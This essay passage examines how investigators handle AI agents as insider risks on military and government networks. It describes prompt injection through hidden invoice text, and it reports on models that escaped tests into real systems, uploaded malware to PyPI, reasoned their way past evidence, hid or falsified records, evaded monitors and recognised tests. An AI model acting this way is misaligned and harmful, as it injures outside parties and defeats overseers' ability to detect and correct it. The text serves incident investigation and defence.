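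The department has the better argument about who should decide a democratic government's policy, but that argument is weaker when applied to technical safeguards. "All lawful purposes" describes what the department may do, and a disloyal employee is by definition acting outside it. A promise in a contract will not stop that employee either. Stopping an insider from using a model to track a former spouse or a political opponent requires a limit built into the model or the system around it.

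OpenAI's agreement with the department was meant to combine the two. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it would keep control of its technical safeguards and keep its cleared staff involved. If that works as described, the model may still refuse some requests from a rogue official. The arrangement also makes some OpenAI engineers insiders on a classified government network, with more influence over the model than almost any of its users.

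## Investigating an incident: the user, an outsider or the model

An AI agent works under the user's account but chooses many of its own steps. This weakens investigators' older assumption that the person logged in did whatever the logs recorded, unless somebody had stolen the password. If an agent leaks a file or wipes a database, the user may have intended the harm, an outsider may have planted instructions in something the agent read, or the model may have gone beyond what anyone asked of it. Misidentifying the cause could leave a spy in place or end an honest employee's career.

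### One leak, three explanations

Planted instructions work because a model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one stretch of text, and may treat a sentence in a document as an order. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The planted sentence can be in white type on a white page, where no human reader would notice it.

Suppose a maintenance planner at an air base has an agent that reads suppliers' emails each night and updates a schedule of spare parts. At 2:14 one morning, the agent emails a supplier a spreadsheet showing which of the base's 60 aircraft cannot fly, and why. The audit log records the planner's account, the time and the attachment, but those details don't show whether the planner, an outsider or the model was responsible.

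If the planner intended the leak, the prompt log might contain a recent change to the agent's instructions that told it to send this supplier "status updates". Payments from the supplier would strengthen the case. Being asleep at 2:14 would not clear the planner, who could have given the instruction days earlier.

If an outsider was responsible, the agent's records might show that it had just opened an invoice with a hidden sentence asking for the latest readiness figures "for reconciliation". Investigators would still have to find out who wrote that sentence, because a disloyal planner could have sent the invoice from a private account to create an excuse.

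If the model overreached, neither the prompts nor the emails would contain an instruction to send the spreadsheet. Perhaps the supplier asked which parts were most urgent, and the agent attached the spreadsheet to answer the question, as a careless clerk might.

| Evidence | User intended it | Outsider planted instructions | Model overreached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's prompts | Request or prepare the leak | Ask only for the schedule | Ask only for the schedule |
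| What the agent read | Nothing that asks for the file | A hidden request for the file | An ordinary question or obstacle |
| The recipient | Has ties to the planner | Has ties to whoever planted the text | Has a normal part in the task |
| Replay without the suspicious prompt or text | The leak stops | The leak stops | There is no such text to remove |

### Replaying the incident

In the replay in the last row, investigators run the agent again on a sealed copy of the system, with and without the suspected cause. If the agent sends the spreadsheet in 14 of 20 runs with the hidden sentence and in none of 20 without it, the sentence almost certainly makes the agent more likely to send the file.

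*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 96 reported incidents. In one, a Replit coding agent had deleted a customer's live database, and the suspected cause was that software tests used the same database. Current models deleted the data in about half of the runs with a shared database and in none of the 15 runs with a separate one. Across all the incidents, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1% of runs without it.

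A failed replay proves less than a successful one. If the harm never occurs in 15 runs, its true rate could still be about 20%, and even after 30 such runs it could be about 11%. Investigators also need the version of the model that was in use at the time of the leak. Wang and colleagues found 23 replications in which the five current models never caused the harm but older or weaker models did. An agency that had updated its model since then might wrongly conclude that the planner was lying.

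The same catalogue suggests that investigators should take ordinary agent errors seriously. Of 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only two involved prompt injection. In the 62 without an attacker, the agent typically did its task but missed a hazard such as the shared database. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products were prompt injections.

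These counts are a poor guide to the likely cause of an incident on a military network. The catalogue excludes incidents with a malicious owner, so it cannot show how often the user is to blame. It also relies on public reports, and people notice a deleted database more readily than a copied file. Foreign intelligence services have more reason to plant instructions for a military agent than for most companies' agents.

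### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The testers had not asked for an attack on a real company, and the assessment does not attribute the behaviour to an outsider's instructions.

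When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet around them was a simulation, and the company took this as a sign that they believed it. By September, after further investigation, it thought it had relied too heavily on those statements. It now blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

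To test this, the company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's steps included a clear statement that the output came from real systems.

The company then replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload. When given stronger evidence that the target was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. Telling the model outright that the computer was live on the public internet stopped the original upload, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

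A model's written reasoning is therefore useful evidence for an investigator, but not a reliable account of wrongdoing. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it. In another of the incidents, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it. Investigators should first review the actions alone, then add the reasoning.

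The conditions were unusual because the models had been told to hack something and ran without the safeguards of the public versions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

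METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A government agency that rents a model may have only its own logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that an investigator who sees only a system's outward behaviour may show that it is harmful, but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in its inputs. Agencies should write the access they need into their contracts, because a supplier under suspicion has little reason to volunteer it.

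### Proposals to treat models as insiders

The official definition of an insider refers to a "person", so an agency could follow the insider threat standards without ever checking a model. Three recent proposals would change that.

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025) is by Paul Martin, who formerly led Britain's agency for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They recommend vetting a model before giving it access, by testing its honesty, its ability to follow instructions and its resistance to manipulation. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for models. Once a model is in use, the organisation would monitor it for unusual behaviour and have models from other companies check its work. Martin and Mercer also urge "extreme caution" before anyone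 deploys a fully autonomous system.

The memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on government networks. It recommends trying to provoke models into misconduct in realistic versions of each job, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded both. Agencies would also define what behaviour disqualifies a model, and how to contain the model, withdraw its permissions and review the case.

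Graves is more concerned with models that influence intelligence analysis, and proposes that each agency have an AI counterintelligence officer who works for the agency and not for the supplier. This officer would track which data each agent had used, which reports it had helped to write, and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. The agency would recheck models periodically, as it does people. It would still treat an ordinary wrong answer as an accuracy problem. The officer would step in where a model had trusted access, some discretion and influence over what the agency believed.

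### Where the comparison fails

Much of personnel security looks for reasons why someone might turn disloyal, such as debts, a gambling habit or relatives abroad. A model has none of these, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Martin and Mercer accept that vetting checks do not carry over directly to models, and suggest a model's training data as the nearest equivalent to a person's debts and associates.

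Investigators can copy a model, return it to its state just before an incident and try a hundred versions of the same question, which they could never do with an employee. They can also run far more tests. By the statistical method that Wang and colleagues use, showing that a model oversteps in fewer than one task in 100,000 would take nearly 400,000 tests without a failure, which would be expensive but possible.

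Such a result would apply only to situations like those tested. Anthropic's pre-release checks had never given a model a task with no permitted solution in a setting that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real. Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Graves cites research in which the internal activity of two Claude models suggested that they recognised tests more often than they said in their written answers.

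Copying a model also copies its faults, so the same flaw is at work under every user's account, whereas a disloyal clerk is only one person. If, to use invented numbers, the model overstepped once in 100,000 tasks and staff gave it two million tasks a week, the agency could expect 20 incidents a week. Withdrawing the model would stop all its users' work, and replacing it could take months, as it did when the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's models.

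The threat of prison deters some people from spying but gives a model no comparable reason to behave. Retraining repairs a model rather than punishing it. Martin and Mercer suggest directing deterrence at outsiders who might try to manipulate models. Penalties can also influence the companies that supply models and the people who use them.

Agencies should therefore borrow the parts of personnel security that deal with access and conduct, such as least privilege, monitoring and repeated checks, but the parts that deal with motive are of little use.

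### Who takes the blame

Calling the model an insider could give a guilty user an excuse. The planner could claim that the agent acted alone, and a jury that had heard about Mythos 5 might find this plausible. Prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. Replays would help, but even 100 clean runs could not rule out a harm rate of almost 4%. Prosecutors would also need evidence about the planner, such as payments or earlier questions to the model.

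In a clearance review, however, doubt counts against the employee, so an honest planner who cannot prove that the agent overreached could lose a clearance without having done anything wrong. Good records therefore protect users as well as the agency.

Managers might also blame the model. Martin and Mercer note that there is no agreement on who should answer for an AI system's actions. A sensible rule would hold people responsible for what they controlled. The planner would answer for the instructions, including any order to get delivery dates at all costs. An administrator who let a scheduling agent email readiness figures outside the base would answer for that permission, and the supplier would answer for dangerous behaviour it knew about and did not disclose. The agency can investigate and restrict the model as it would an insider without excusing any of them.

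### Stopping the person and the agents

The first steps should not wait for an answer about who was responsible:

1. Suspend the person's accounts as a precaution, without treating this as a finding of guilt. The Akhter brothers' employer left a connection open after dismissing them.
2. Pause every agent working for that person, including scheduled agents and any that those agents have started. Disabling a login may not stop a job that is already running on a server.
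3. Withdraw the passwords and access keys that the agents hold. Some may belong to the software and not to the user, as in the confused deputy problem.
4. Preserve the logs and everything needed for a replay.
5. Assess the damage.

Pausing an agent is better than deleting it, because its working memory may show what it was about to do. The main difficulty is getting someone to act early enough. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that early signals could have led to an earlier response.

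On-call staff should be able to pause an agent before they understand its behaviour, and restarting it should require approval from someone more senior. This is easy to justify for an agent that schedules spare parts. But if an agent is helping to track missiles, the agency needs people ready to take over before anyone pauses it.

The breach also shows how hard it can be to find out whose agent is responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised this. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the general problem that a victim sees an agent's requests but not the account or operator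 behind them. An agency that ties every agent to a named user should be able to trace an agent much faster on its own network.

The later steps depend on the cause. If the planner intended the leak, investigators should look for earlier leaks and accomplices. If the model overreached, the agency should restrict that function for everyone. If an outsider planted the text, the agency must remove it and find every other agent that read it. Some agents save notes for later tasks, so the instruction may remain in those notes after the invoice is removed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that operators may retrain a model when they should isolate its memory, or blame the user when the decisive input came from an untrusted source.

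*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends giving investigators activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. To replay the incident, they would also need the exact model version, its standing instructions and permissions, and the documents as they were when the agent read them. All of this should be stored where agents cannot change it. After the Hugging Face breach, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined.

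### What the model read and wrote

A traditional damage assessment starts with the files that a suspect opened, copied or printed. If the suspect used an agent, that list may be far too short. Suppose the planner opened six files in a month while the agent read 400 and condensed them into nightly summaries. A spy could memorise the summaries without ever opening the other 394 files. Combining files could also make the summaries more sensitive than any single source, for example if separate repair records together showed when the base would have too few aircraft for a mission.

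Assessors therefore need three lists. The first covers everything that definitely left the network, here the spreadsheet. The second covers every answer the planner saw, which assessors should treat as lost if the planner was disloyal. The third and longest covers everything the agent read, which is the most that could have escaped through it. Without the third list, assessors might have to guess how much was lost, as the CIA did after the Vault 7 theft.

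The damage may also include decisions that people based on the agent's work. Graves points out that a company can repair its model but cannot recall an intelligence estimate that the model helped to shape. Suppose the hidden sentence in the invoice had also caused the agent to understate a shortage of fuel pumps in its summary. The base commander might have cancelled an order for pumps as a result, and fixing the agent would not reinstate the order. The assessors would have to find out who received the agent's summaries, check the summaries against the original documents and tell the recipients which decisions to reconsider.
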